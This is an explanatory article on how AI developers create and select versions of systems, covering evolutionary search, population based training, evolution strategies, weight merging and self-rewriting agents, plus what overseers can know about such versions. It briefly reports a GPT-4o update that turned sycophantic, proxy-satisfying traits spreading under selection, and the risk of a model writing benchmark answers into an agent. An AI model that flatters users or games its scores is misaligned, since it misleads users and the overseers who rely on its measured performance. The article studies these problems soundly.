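# Generating and selecting among versions of an AI system: methods and oversight problems

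## The basic procedure: vary, score, keep

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually make several versions, measure them, keep the ones that score best and build the next versions from those. Sometimes a team does this by hand over months, choosing between two candidates for release, and sometimes a program makes and scores the candidates without human involvement. Both follow the same basic procedure, which is decades old. Bäck, Hammel and Schwefel (1997), in *Evolutionary Computation*, summarize it as a short loop that creates and scores some candidates, then repeatedly varies, scores and selects them until a stopping rule ends the run.

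A version is an AI system with a particular set of weights (the numbers set by training, billions of them in a large language model), prompts (the written instructions it receives), tools and surrounding code. Changing any of these creates a new version. The variation step produces new versions, either from existing ones or from scratch. The selection criterion is the score or rule used to decide which versions to keep. The population is the set of versions that exist at one time and compete with each other. A version's lineage is its chain of ancestors, with the change made at each step.

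### A small example

In this invented example, a shop wants an assistant to answer customers' written enquiries. The shop writes four sets of instructions for each of two language models, which gives eight versions, A to H. Each version answers 200 enquiries. Its score is the percentage of those customers who do not write again within three days.

| Round 1 | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
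| Score | 61 | 58 | 70 | 64 | 55 | 73 | 66 | 62 |
| **Round 2** | **C1** | **C2** | **C3** | **C4** | **F1** | **F2** | **F3** | **F4** |
| Score | 69 | 77 | 72 | 65 | 71 | 76 | 68 | 74 |

After round 1 the shop keeps C and F and drops the other six. It then makes four new versions of each, with one change per version: C1 has a new opening paragraph in its instructions, C2 can look up the customer's order, and so on. Half of the new versions score lower than their parent, which hardly matters because the shop will drop them. The average score has risen from 63.6 to 71.5 and the best from 73 to 77, and nobody had to know in advance which change would help. C2 and F2 become the parents of round 3.

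Selection pressure is how strongly the criterion determines which versions survive. Beyer and Schwefel (2002), in *Evolution strategies*, measure it as the number of new versions divided by the number of parents, which here is eight divided by two, or four. If the shop kept all eight, the scores would not affect the next round and the population would change at random. The shop must also decide whether parents may compete with their offspring. If they may, a good version stays until something beats it, but the search can stall. If the shop retires every parent after one round, it can lose its best version, and Beyer and Schwefel warn that such a search can drift away from good solutions altogether.

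The shop wants customers' problems solved, but it measures their silence. Silence is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the property the developer cares about. It is usually a fair one, because a customer whose refund has arrived has no reason to write. But a customer who has given up is also silent. Suppose F has a brusque manner that makes some customers give up. In round 1, one version in eight had that manner. In round 2, four in eight probably have it, though nobody chose or measured brusqueness.

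### The contrast with gradient descent

Most of a language model's training works differently. Gradient descent adjusts one system in small steps. The training program runs the model on some examples, measures the error in its output, and computes for every weight how the error would change if that weight went up a little. Then it moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the error:

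$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the error, $\nabla L$ for the list of slopes (one per weight) and $\eta$ for the step size.

Gradient descent is hard to beat where it applies, because one calculation yields a slope for each of several billion weights, while scoring one version yields a single number. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a similar limit in teaching, where a teacher who communicates only through rewards and punishments cannot convey more information than the number of rewards and punishments given.

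Gradient descent requires an error that changes smoothly as the system is adjusted, which a choice between two tools does not provide. Selection requires only a score, so it can act on anything a developer can score, including a prompt, a program or a large group of cooperating agents. *Evolution of Neural Networks* (Miikkulainen, Risi and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial by advocates of the approach, adds that gradually improving one solution leads to the best solution nearby, whereas a population of widely varied solutions lets the search make large jumps.

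Selection can be used even on a model's weights. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) set out to train models whose statements about their own knowledge match what they can answer. The score depends on how the model's direct answer relates to its separate statement about whether it knows the answer, and this relation is awkward for standard gradient methods. Scoring altered copies of the model avoids the difficulty because each copy needs only one score for the two outputs together.

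That experiment used evolution strategies, a family of methods that blurs the line between selection and gradient descent. In the form now common for language models, the program makes $N$ copies of the model and adds a different set of small random changes, $\epsilon_i$, to the weights of each. It scores every copy and rescales the scores so that an average copy gets zero. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) gives the update as

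$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \frac{\alpha}{N} \left( Z_1 \epsilon_1 + Z_2 \epsilon_2 + \dots + Z_N \epsilon_N \right)$$

where $Z_i$ is the rescaled score of copy $i$ and $\alpha$ the step size. The weights move towards the random changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below. No single copy survives. The population exists for one step, and then there is one system again, as in gradient descent, although nobody has computed a gradient.

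*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applied this kind of search to the weights of multi-billion-parameter models. Researchers had long assumed that this would take thousands of copies per step, but *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) reports that 30 were enough. In the puzzle Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 28, 3, 4 and 52 make 44 as 28 + 52/4 + 3. Miikkulainen and colleagues report 36% accuracy on Countdown for evolution strategies, against 18% and 21% for two standard reinforcement learning methods, which also learn from scores but turn them into gradients. One arithmetic puzzle is weak evidence for a general ranking of the methods, but it does show that the old objection, that a language model has too many weights for vary-and-score search, no longer holds.

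### Where versions come from in ordinary development

A developer can follow this procedure without calling it that. Training a model twice on the same data with different random seeds (numbers that determine, among other things, the starting weights and the order of the examples) gives two versions. Changing a training setting, such as the step size or the mix of data, also gives a new version. Training programs save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intervals, and the developer may prefer an earlier checkpoint to the last one. Population based training makes the selection explicit by having training runs compete. After training, developers can vary the prompts and, for agents, the scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and program code around a language model that let it carry out tasks. Engineers revise scaffolds frequently, and some agents now rewrite their own code.

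A new prompt is worth counting as a new version because it can change how a system behaves even when the weights stay the same. In June 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of one language model, with Fable 5 for general use. The company's tests found that the model had got worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt on claude.ai, the instructions that precede every conversation there, and left fixing the weights to future releases. With the successor, Mythos 5.1, it again found that safety instructions in the system prompt improved the handling of harmful requests. So testing the model without the system prompt means testing a different system from the one website visitors use.

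At the final stage, choosing whether to release a candidate, the population is often just two versions: the candidate and the one already in use. The GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had gone through five major updates by May 2025, according to Willison (2025), a commentary on OpenAI's account of one that went wrong. That update had made the model sycophantic, or prone to flattery and agreement. By OpenAI's account, the candidate had done well in evaluations and in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old and compare the results. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy, so the scores did not reflect their concern. OpenAI launched the update, then withdrew it and called the launch a mistake. Much as in the invented example of the brusque shop assistant, a trait that the criterion did not cover got through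 because the candidate scored well.

### From the child machine to evolutionary algorithms

Turing proposed this loop in a 1950 paper, before computers could do much with it. He suggested programming a child's mind and educating it, instead of programming an adult's. Since the first child machine would surely be a poor one, the experimenter should teach it, see how well it learns, then try another and compare. In Turing's analogy with evolution, the structure of the child machine corresponds to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and natural selection to "judgment of the experimenter". He expected the experimenter to be faster than nature, partly because survival of the fittest is a slow way of measuring advantages, and partly because the experimenter need not rely on random changes and, after tracing the cause of a weakness, can probably think of a change that will fix it.

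Nine years later, Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* described a working loop with a population of two. His program scored a board position by a weighted sum of features, such as which side had more pieces. One copy, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while the other, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta adopted Alpha's scoring system. When Alpha had lost about three times, the program set Alpha's largest adjustable weight to zero to get it out of a dead end. Samuel soon worried that Beta might adopt a bad system after a lucky win, so he changed the rule to require a majority of wins. Alpha had 16 wins and 12 losses in the 28 games before the change, and 18 wins, 4 losses and 6 draws in the 28 games after it. The improvement can't be attributed to the new rule alone, because Samuel made several other changes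 at the same time and a programming error switched off the adoption step for part of the second series.

Samuel also had to fix the sign of the piece-advantage term himself, because with the sign reversed the program would learn to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which the aim is to lose one's pieces. Making the term compulsory prevented another problem. Alpha learned by making its score for the current position agree with its score for positions several moves ahead. Without the term, a program could achieve perfect agreement by counting the squares on the board, which never change, and learn nothing about checkers. In present terms, agreement between scores was a proxy for good play, and Samuel had spotted how a program could satisfy it without playing well.

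In the 1960s three groups developed the idea independently, and according to Bäck and colleagues, researchers in the different branches remained isolated from each other until the early 1990s. *Intelligent decision-making through a simulation of evolution* (Fogel, Owens and Walsh, 1965) describes how the San Diego group evolved simple abstract machines to predict the next symbol in a sequence. The group mutated a machine, scored parent and offspring on the sequence so far, and made the higher scorer the new parent. In one test the predictions reached 51.5% correct. The figure rose to 80% when the program also received the signal that drove the sequence, and fell to 40.5% when it received an unrelated signal instead. The drop occurred because the program was searching the unrelated signal for information it did not contain.

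In June 1964, students at the Technical University of Berlin put a jointed plate in a wind tunnel and looked for the shape with the least drag. Adjusting one joint at a time left the plate stuck in an S-shaped fold, as did following the local slope. Beyer and Schwefel, one of whom was among the students, recall that the strategy that worked had only two rules: change all the variables at once, mostly slightly and at random, and keep the new setting unless it is worse. John Holland, working in Ann Arbor, emphasized mating in *Genetic Algorithms*. His programs cut two high-scoring strings of ones and zeros at the same point and exchanged the ends, so that an offspring could combine partial solutions from both parents. Random mutation changed about one symbol in 10,000, mainly to keep the population from becoming uniform.

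All of these pioneers recognized that selection can produce a result without showing why it works. The Berlin method later produced a nozzle so oddly shaped that it took a while for anyone to understand the flow that made it work so well. Holland saw it as an advantage that one could "breed" programs whose structure no person fully understands. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, but still able to predict its behaviour to some extent.

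Ignorance of this kind does little harm with a nozzle, which has one job that the test rig measures. But an AI system that talks to millions of people does many things that no score covers. This raises the question of how far the selected versions have the property the developer wanted, and which other traits come with a high score. It also raises the question of what an overseer, such as a safety team, regulator or customer, can know about versions that nobody designed in detail, when there are many of them and the tests have covered only a few.

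## Versions made by training and by combining weights

A training run uses data, a list of settings and a random seed to produce one set of weights. The simplest way to get several versions is to repeat the run. If the developer changes only the seed, the results differ by chance, and two models with equal scores may still differ in ways the score does not measure. The developer can also vary the settings to search for a better model. In random search, a program draws each setting at random from a range, fully trains one model with each set of settings, and keeps the model that scores best.

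The runs in a random search are independent, so with enough machines a hundred take no longer than one. Jaderberg (2017), in *Population based training of neural networks*, points out that usually only a small fraction of the runs get good settings and the rest waste computer time. Tuning by hand wastes less, but the researcher has to wait for each run to finish before planning the next, so tuning can take months. No version in a random search is derived from another, so a developer who stores the code, data, settings and seed of each run has a complete record of where each version came from.

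### Successive halving

Bad settings often perform badly early in training, so a developer can save a lot of computation by stopping those runs. In *Hyperband*, Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016) describe a method called successive halving, which gives every setting a little training, scores the results, drops the worst, and gives the rest more training. In their main example, they keep a third of the settings each time instead of half, and measure training in passes through the training data.

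| Round | Settings left | Units for each | Units in the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 81 |
| 2 | 27 | 3 | 81 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| 4 | 3 | 27 | 81 |
| 5 | 1 | 81 | 81 |

The total is 405 units if every round starts training afresh, or 297 if the developer saves the weights after each round and continues from there. Training all 81 settings fully would take 81 × 81 = 6,561 units, about sixteen times as much as the 405.

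This method depends on early rankings predicting late ones, a condition that *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) states. It drops a setting that learns slowly in round 1, even if that setting would have ended well. Hyperband reduces this risk by running several schedules, ranging from 81 settings with one unit each to five settings with 81 units each. On a small network for recognizing digits, neither of these extremes worked best, and Hyperband came close to the best single schedule. On three harder image tasks, it was more than 20 times faster than random search.

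The selected version still has no parent versions, but its settings and seed are no longer a complete record of how it was produced, because they do not show that it was chosen over 80 others. A reviewer who wants to know how strong the selection pressure was also needs a list of the rejected versions.

### Population based training

In successive halving a weak run simply ends. Population based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, introduced at DeepMind, replaces it with a copy of a strong one. A common form of the algorithm goes like this:

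1. Start a population of models with random weights and random settings.
2. Train all of them in parallel by gradient descent for a while (2,000 steps in a translation experiment).
3. Score each model.
4. Overwrite every model in the bottom fifth with the weights and settings of a random model from the top fifth.
5. Multiply each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8, at random.
6. Go back to step 2. When training ends, keep the best scorer.

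Much of the method's appeal is that the score in step 3 need not be the error that gradient descent reduces in step 2. Jaderberg and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has only two weights, both starting at 0.9. The true score is 1.2 minus the squares of the two weights, so it peaks at 1.2 when both weights are zero. One run can shrink only the first weight, and the other only the second. On their own, both runs get stuck at a score of about 0.4. If the weaker run copies the stronger one every four steps and then slightly changes the direction in which it moves the weights, the pair reaches the optimum, with most of the gain coming from the copying.

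Tests on real tasks compared the method with random search, using the same number of models and training steps. In a set of 3D maze and puzzle games, average performance rose from 93% to 106% of the human level. On four Atari games it rose from 147% to 181%, and on small StarCraft II tasks only from 36% to 39%. For translation, the baseline was instead a schedule that researchers had tuned heavily by hand. The method raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 0.52 points on the texts used for selection and by 0.35, a third less, on separate test texts.

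The method also has a known weakness in that it favors whatever helps immediately. A smaller step size often brings a quick improvement, whereas good hand-made schedules keep the step size high for much of the run. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) argues that favoring immediate gains can therefore leave the models worse at the end of training. Very small populations make the problem worse. Jaderberg and colleagues got erratic results with ten models or fewer and consistent gains with 20 to 40.

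Each version in such a run has one parent at a time, so the DeepMind team could draw the run as a family tree, with a branch wherever one model overwrote another. The tree matters because the final settings are a poor description of the winning model, whose weights may have been trained under dozens of settings on several machines. When the researchers trained models with the final settings from the start, the results were worse. Copying also means that models that started out unrelated come to share ancestors. Because a model that finds something useful while exploring quickly spreads through the population, as Jaderberg and colleagues note, any unwanted behavior in that model would spread with it.

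#### A mathematical account

*Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (Borghi, Im and Pareschi, 2026) treats population based training as two processes at different speeds. Inside each model, gradient descent changes the weights quickly while the settings stay fixed. Across the population, selection and random mutation change the settings slowly. In the paper's version of the algorithm, the chance of copying a model is proportional to $e^{F}$, where $F$ is the model's score.

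Suppose training is so fast that, between selections, the weights have time to settle. They don't settle at one point, because training is noisy, but into a stable spread of outcomes $\mu(\theta \mid h)$ that depends on the settings. Selection then acts on the settings through a single quantity, the effective fitness:

$$\bar F(h) = \log \int e^{F(\theta,h)} \, \mu(\theta \mid h) \, d\theta$$

This is a kind of average score over all the versions that settings $h$ tend to produce, with extra weight on the better ones. If each round of selection and mutation is also small, the share $\rho(h)$ of the population with settings $h$ follows

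$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} = \rho \left( \bar F(h) - \langle \bar F \rangle \right) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \Delta \rho$$

where $\langle \bar F \rangle$ is the population's average. Settings with above-average effective fitness become more common, and the last term spreads the population out through mutations of size $\sigma$. Mathematical biologists use equations of the same type for evolving populations.

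By the main convergence theorem, if the selection pressure is high enough, the population's average settings approach the best ones exponentially fast, to within any chosen tolerance. The theorem requires that there be a single best choice of settings and that the initial population already cover it. Large neural networks will rarely meet these conditions, so the theorem is more an explanation of why the method can work than a guarantee that it will.

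In one simulation, Borghi and colleagues trained 100 models on an error that differed slightly from the score used to select them. The median score jumped after each selection, then fell until the next one because gradient descent was still reducing the mismatched error. Someone who checked the models right after a selection would have overestimated how good they would be a few steps later.

In a second test, small networks learned to balance a pole on a cart. Averaging each network's score over more of its recent attempts gave steadier and more accurate results. This fits the theory, in which selection acts on what the settings usually produce, because a single lucky attempt is a poor measure of that.

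### Evolution strategies

Population based training leaves the fine adjustment of weights to gradient descent, while evolution strategies adjust the weights using only scores. They make many copies of a model, change each copy's weights at random, and score the copies. They then update the model's weights by the average of these random changes, each multiplied by its copy's rescaled score.

An invented case with one weight and four copies shows the arithmetic. The random changes are +1, −1, +0.5 and −0.5, and the copies score 70, 50, 65 and 55. The mean is 60 and the standard deviation 7.9, so the rescaled scores are 1.26, −1.26, 0.63 and −0.63. The update is

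$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \frac{\alpha}{4}\left(1.26 + 1.26 + 0.32 + 0.32\right) = \theta_{\text{old}} + 0.79\,\alpha$$

All four copies push the weight up, including the two that scored badly, since a low score after a downward change is also a reason to go up. (If the scores are noisy, the program may of course rank the copies wrongly, a problem that Wang and Lu (2026) study in *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*.)

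Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, explain what this average estimates. If $F$ is the score and $\sigma$ the size of the random changes, then

$$\nabla_\theta \, \mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\right] = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\right]$$

The left side is the slope of the average score of versions close to $\theta$. This slope exists even where the score itself jumps. Because of the averaging, the search favours weights whose neighbours also score well.

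The same team spread the work over 1,440 processors. A computer can regenerate a random change exactly from its seed, so the processors only had to exchange scores, not the long lists of numbers that make up the changes. This let the team train a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes. To match a standard reinforcement learning method on most Atari games, the method needed 3 to 10 times as much data, but less computation per unit of data. The score rewarded walking in any style, and some of the humanoids walked sideways or backwards, which the researchers never saw with the reinforcement learning method they compared.

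*Evolution Strategies at Scale*, which brought the method to whole language models, also rebuilds the noise from seeds. This makes the record of a model's ancestry unusually compact. A run of 500 steps with 30 copies per step is recorded as 15,000 seeds and 15,000 scores. Anyone who also had the starting weights and the same code could in principle rebuild the final model and every intermediate version.

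This method is slow for large models because graphics chips are fastest when many calculations share the same weights, and here every copy has its own. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, build each random change from two thin matrices instead of one full one, and report a hundredfold speed-up for billion-parameter models with large populations. According to the formula in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), an analysis of this method, using thin matrices for a 4,096 by 4,096 block of weights cuts the random numbers needed per copy from 16.8 million to 8,192 and raises the variance of the estimate by only about 0.1%.

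#### How good are the resulting models?

Researchers usually compare evolution strategies with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, evolution strategies outperformed GRPO on the Countdown puzzle for all seven models tested. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used the same evolution strategies code on four mathematical tasks and found that GRPO did better in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by three or four points.

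The two studies' results are hard to reconcile. For one small Qwen model on Countdown, GRPO reached at most 14.8% in the first study and 56.4% in the second, while evolution strategies reached 37.3% and 53.0%. Because the GRPO baseline differed by about 40 points between research teams, the 20-point lead for evolution strategies in the first study reflects tuning more than the method itself.

While training a model on Countdown, Abdi and colleagues also tracked an ability that the Countdown score did not cover, using HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for an everyday description. With evolution strategies, the Countdown score levelled off after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, eventually to about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. A developer looking only at Countdown would have seen no difference between the evolution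 strategies model at step 200 and at step 500. GRPO also left about 95% of the weights practically unchanged, while evolution strategies altered most of them, and the total change was about a thousand times larger.

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that the large weight change does not cause the forgetting. A small subset of the larger weight changes accounted for the improvement on the task, and most of the rest did little. With suitable training settings, the models largely kept their other abilities. The paper attributes the earlier result to overfitting to a small training set, and Abdi and colleagues had trained on only 200 examples per task. Overfitting seems the more likely explanation, but a developer who also has only 200 examples could still face the same forgetting.

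Ba and colleagues measured how often a model answers a question correctly on the first attempt, and how often at least one of 16 or 32 attempts is correct. GRPO improved first-attempt accuracy more than evolution strategies did. But in 15 of 18 comparisons after training on grade-school mathematics, GRPO left the model worse than before on both the 16-attempt and 32-attempt measures, apparently because the model had narrowed to fewer ways of solving a problem. Evolution strategies improved all three measures on average. The two methods can therefore produce versions with similar headline scores but different weaknesses. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* likewise found equal accuracy with different changes to the weights.

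### Random changes to a finished model

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) reduces this procedure to little more than random changes. Its method, RandOpt, makes up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a trained model, scores each on a small set of examples, and keeps the best 50, without repeating the process. All 50 versions then answer each question, and RandOpt uses the majority answer.

Gan and Isola found that a substantial fraction of random changes to a large trained model's weights improve its score on a given task, and that this fraction grows with model size. This is surprising because choosing all the weights at random, with no training, has practically no chance of producing a useful language model. Most of the improved versions are specialists, so a change that helps with arithmetic tends to hurt performance on other tasks. With equal training computation, the 50-version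 vote mostly matched or beat GRPO and evolution strategies, although part of the gain came from better formatting of answers. The vote also takes 50 times as much computation to run as a single model, unless the developer trains one model to imitate the group.

Gan and Isola took this as evidence that the space around a large model is thick with experts. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then showed that most of them do not depend on changing the weights. A language model writes by giving every possible next word or word fragment a number and, in these tests, choosing the highest. Dufour and colleagues left the weights alone and gave each version a fixed random preference, added to those numbers, for some fragments over others. They also tried plain repeated sampling from the unchanged model, with a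 vote but no selection. These are their accuracies for a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model, in per cent:

| Task | Unchanged model | Vote, altered weights | Vote, altered outputs | Vote, repeated sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| Chemical reactions (USPTO) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

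On Countdown, voting alone explains all of the gain. Selection adds something on the chemistry task, and Dufour and colleagues found that it matters more for weaker models, where it removes versions that would make the vote less accurate. The chemistry figure should be treated with caution. In a like-for-like comparison, altered outputs scored 42.7% and altered weights 39.4%, but this was partly because altered outputs named the most common type of reaction more often. When every type counted equally, altered outputs scored 26.7% and altered weights 29.7%.

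The idea of nearby experts still holds in a weaker form. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a search that tried 300 random changes to each model, selected the best 20, and retested those on questions not used to choose them. On GSM8K, 12 of 18 models had at least one altered version that counted as an expert. The other six had none, so not every trained model has a thicket of nearby experts.

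The ancestry of an altered version consists only of the original model, a seed and the size of the noise. But customers would use a group of 50 versions, so the record for that system needs all 50 seeds. When the outputs are altered instead of the weights, the versions can't be told apart by their weights, because all 50 members have the same weights file and differ only in a list of numbers applied afterwards.

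### Merging

A developer can also combine existing models into one by arithmetic on their weights. The simplest merge is a weighted average. With $K$ parents whose weights correspond one to one,

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = w_1\theta_1 + w_2\theta_2 + \dots + w_K\theta_K, \qquad w_1 + \dots + w_K = 1$$

The parents are usually copies of one model that developers have trained further for different purposes. Merging them requires no training data and takes one pass through the weights, and the merged model takes no more compute to run than one parent.

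Averaging models does not always preserve their strengths. Dufour and colleagues tested an average of randomly altered models. On Countdown, it scored 68.4%, barely above the unchanged model, while the vote scored 91.7%. On MATH-500, the averaged model scored slightly below the unchanged model.

*Model Merging* (2026) describes Fisher-weighted merging, a refinement of plain averaging that gives a parent more influence over the weights its performance depends on most. The method estimates this dependence from how sharply the parent's error rises when a weight changes. Suppose a weight is 0.2 in one parent and 0.8 in the other. A plain average gives 0.5. If the weight matters three times as much to the first parent's performance, the merged value is 0.35.

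A developer can search for the mixing proportions instead of calculating them by formula. *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024) describes an evolutionary search over merging recipes. A recipe may set different mixing proportions for each layer of the network, or it may leave the layers unchanged and route a text through some layers of one parent and then some of another. The search builds a model from each recipe, scores it, and makes new recipes from the best ones. The aim is a merged model that outperforms each of its parents.

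The program does no gradient descent, so the computation goes into scoring every candidate. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends Bayesian optimization as an alternative that uses the results so far to predict which recipe to try next. This method produces competitive merges with far fewer evaluations, particularly when only the mixing proportions vary. Evolutionary search remains better for discovering new arrangements of layers.

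A merged model has several parents, so its ancestry is a network rather than a tree. Five generations of merging models in pairs can give a version 32 different original ancestors. Each parent has its own training data and selection history, and may come from a different company. The recipe for a merge is a short list of the parents, the proportions for each layer and, where it applies, the order of the layers. Anyone with the parents' weights can check the recipe by repeating the arithmetic. But if one parent came without a record of its training, every model merged from it will also have an incomplete training record.

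## Versions made by rewriting an agent's prompts, tools and code

A developer can also produce new versions by changing the scaffold around the language model without changing the model itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes scaffold changes as usually faster than changes to the model and easier to undo. They also suit a developer who uses another company's model and cannot change its weights.

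The simplest method of this kind evolves prompts, as the shop in the invented example did, but a language model writes the variations. Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes notes its system kept while rewriting an agent that predicts whether a conference accepted a paper. Version 55 was right 63% of the time but predicted acceptance for only a quarter of the papers. Version 64 was right 61% of the time and predicted acceptance for about half. Two versions later, an overcorrection had raised predicted acceptances to 94% and lowered accuracy to 52%, so the next prompt listed explicit grounds for rejection and made rejection the default in borderline cases.

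Rewriting a prompt changes only the model's instructions. The scaffold's code also determines which tools the model has, how many attempts it makes and what happens when an attempt fails. Since language models can write code, an agent can edit its own scaffold.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) describes a theoretical program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove that a realistic change to a coding agent will help. A new tool for running tests, for example, might help one model and hinder another. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces proof with testing. It also keeps an archive of past versions, including weaker ones, from which new versions can be made.

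Their main experiment used SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent edits the project's code, and tests it has not seen determine whether it solved the issue. The search goes like this:

1. Start with one agent, which consists of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two tools. One tool runs commands, and the other views or overwrites whole files.
2. Pick a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
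3. Give a second model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the log of a task it failed. This model proposes one general improvement.
4. Have the parent make that change to its own code. The result is the child.
5. Test the child on 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more. If it solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks in the archive's top two, add another 140, for a total of 200.
6. Add the child to the archive if it still works, even if it scored below its parent. Go back to step 2.

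The agent's "self-improvement" thus comes partly from o1, although Zhang and colleagues see no fundamental reason the agent could not diagnose its own failures.

In step 2, an agent that solves a share $\alpha$ of its tasks and has $n$ working children gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha - 0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1 + n}$$

and its chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Suppose the archive holds three agents. One solves 50% of tasks and has four working children, one solves 40% and has none, and one solves 20% and has none. Their weights are 0.10, 0.27 and 0.05, so their chances are about 24%, 65% and 11%. The best agent has already had several turns, so the search now favours the second best, and even the weakest has a real chance.

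#### Results

The search ran for 80 iterations, which took about two weeks on SWE-bench. The share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% for the first agent to 50.0% for the best. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. These results are from 2025 and used language models released in 2024 and early 2025. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., August 2026) reported raising a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%, also by changing only the scaffold.

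Many of the changes were ordinary engineering. For example, one let the editing tool show selected lines and replace a single passage. Later agents made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best one, so part of the gain probably comes from spending more computation on each task.

Zhang and colleagues ran weakened forms of the search to find out which parts of the design mattered. The Polyglot figures here come from a 50-task subset, on which the first agent scored 14.0%.

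| Search | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always modify the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, always modify the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the first agent made all the changes (second row), the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full method, so most of the gain did not depend on agents improving themselves. Removing the archive reduced the gain much more. The gaps on Polyglot are unlikely to be due to chance, since three runs of the full method averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

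Keeping weaker ancestors helped because a change that lowers the score can still be a good basis for later changes. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, the children at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents. A search that always modified the best agent would not have built on them. Keeping an archive of old versions also protects against bad edits. Only about half of the children in the full search could still edit code. Without an archive, a child that works but performs poorly becomes the basis for everything that follows. An archive also lets the search return to an old version and try the same idea again with different code.

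#### Do the improvements carry over?

The model that proposed changes could see the benchmark's hidden tests, so it could have written answers into the agent. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and code changes and found no sign of this. The evolved agents' results on a different benchmark are stronger evidence against it. The best agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. The best agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the first agent.

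Swapping the language model gave mixed results. On SWE-bench, the evolved scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5% and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. But the scaffold evolved on Polyglot with o3-mini added only about one percentage point when paired with either of two Claude models. A scaffold that greatly improves one model may therefore do little for another, so a developer who changes the model needs to retest the scaffold with it.

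### Judging a version by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine favours parents with high scores, assuming that a better coding agent will also make better changes to itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this assumption by comparing agents' scores with the best score among their descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's runs, the correlation was only 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. Some strong agents had disappointing descendants, and some mediocre ones started good lineages.

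The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead pools the test results of an agent and all its descendants:

$$\text{value of agent } a = \frac{\text{tasks solved by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by } a \text{ and its descendants}}$$

In a hypothetical example, agent P solves 4 of 10 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 30, so its value is 24/40, or 60%. Agent Q solves 6 of 10 tasks but its descendants solve only 8 of 30, so its value is 14/40, or 35%. P is the more promising parent, even though Q itself has the better score.

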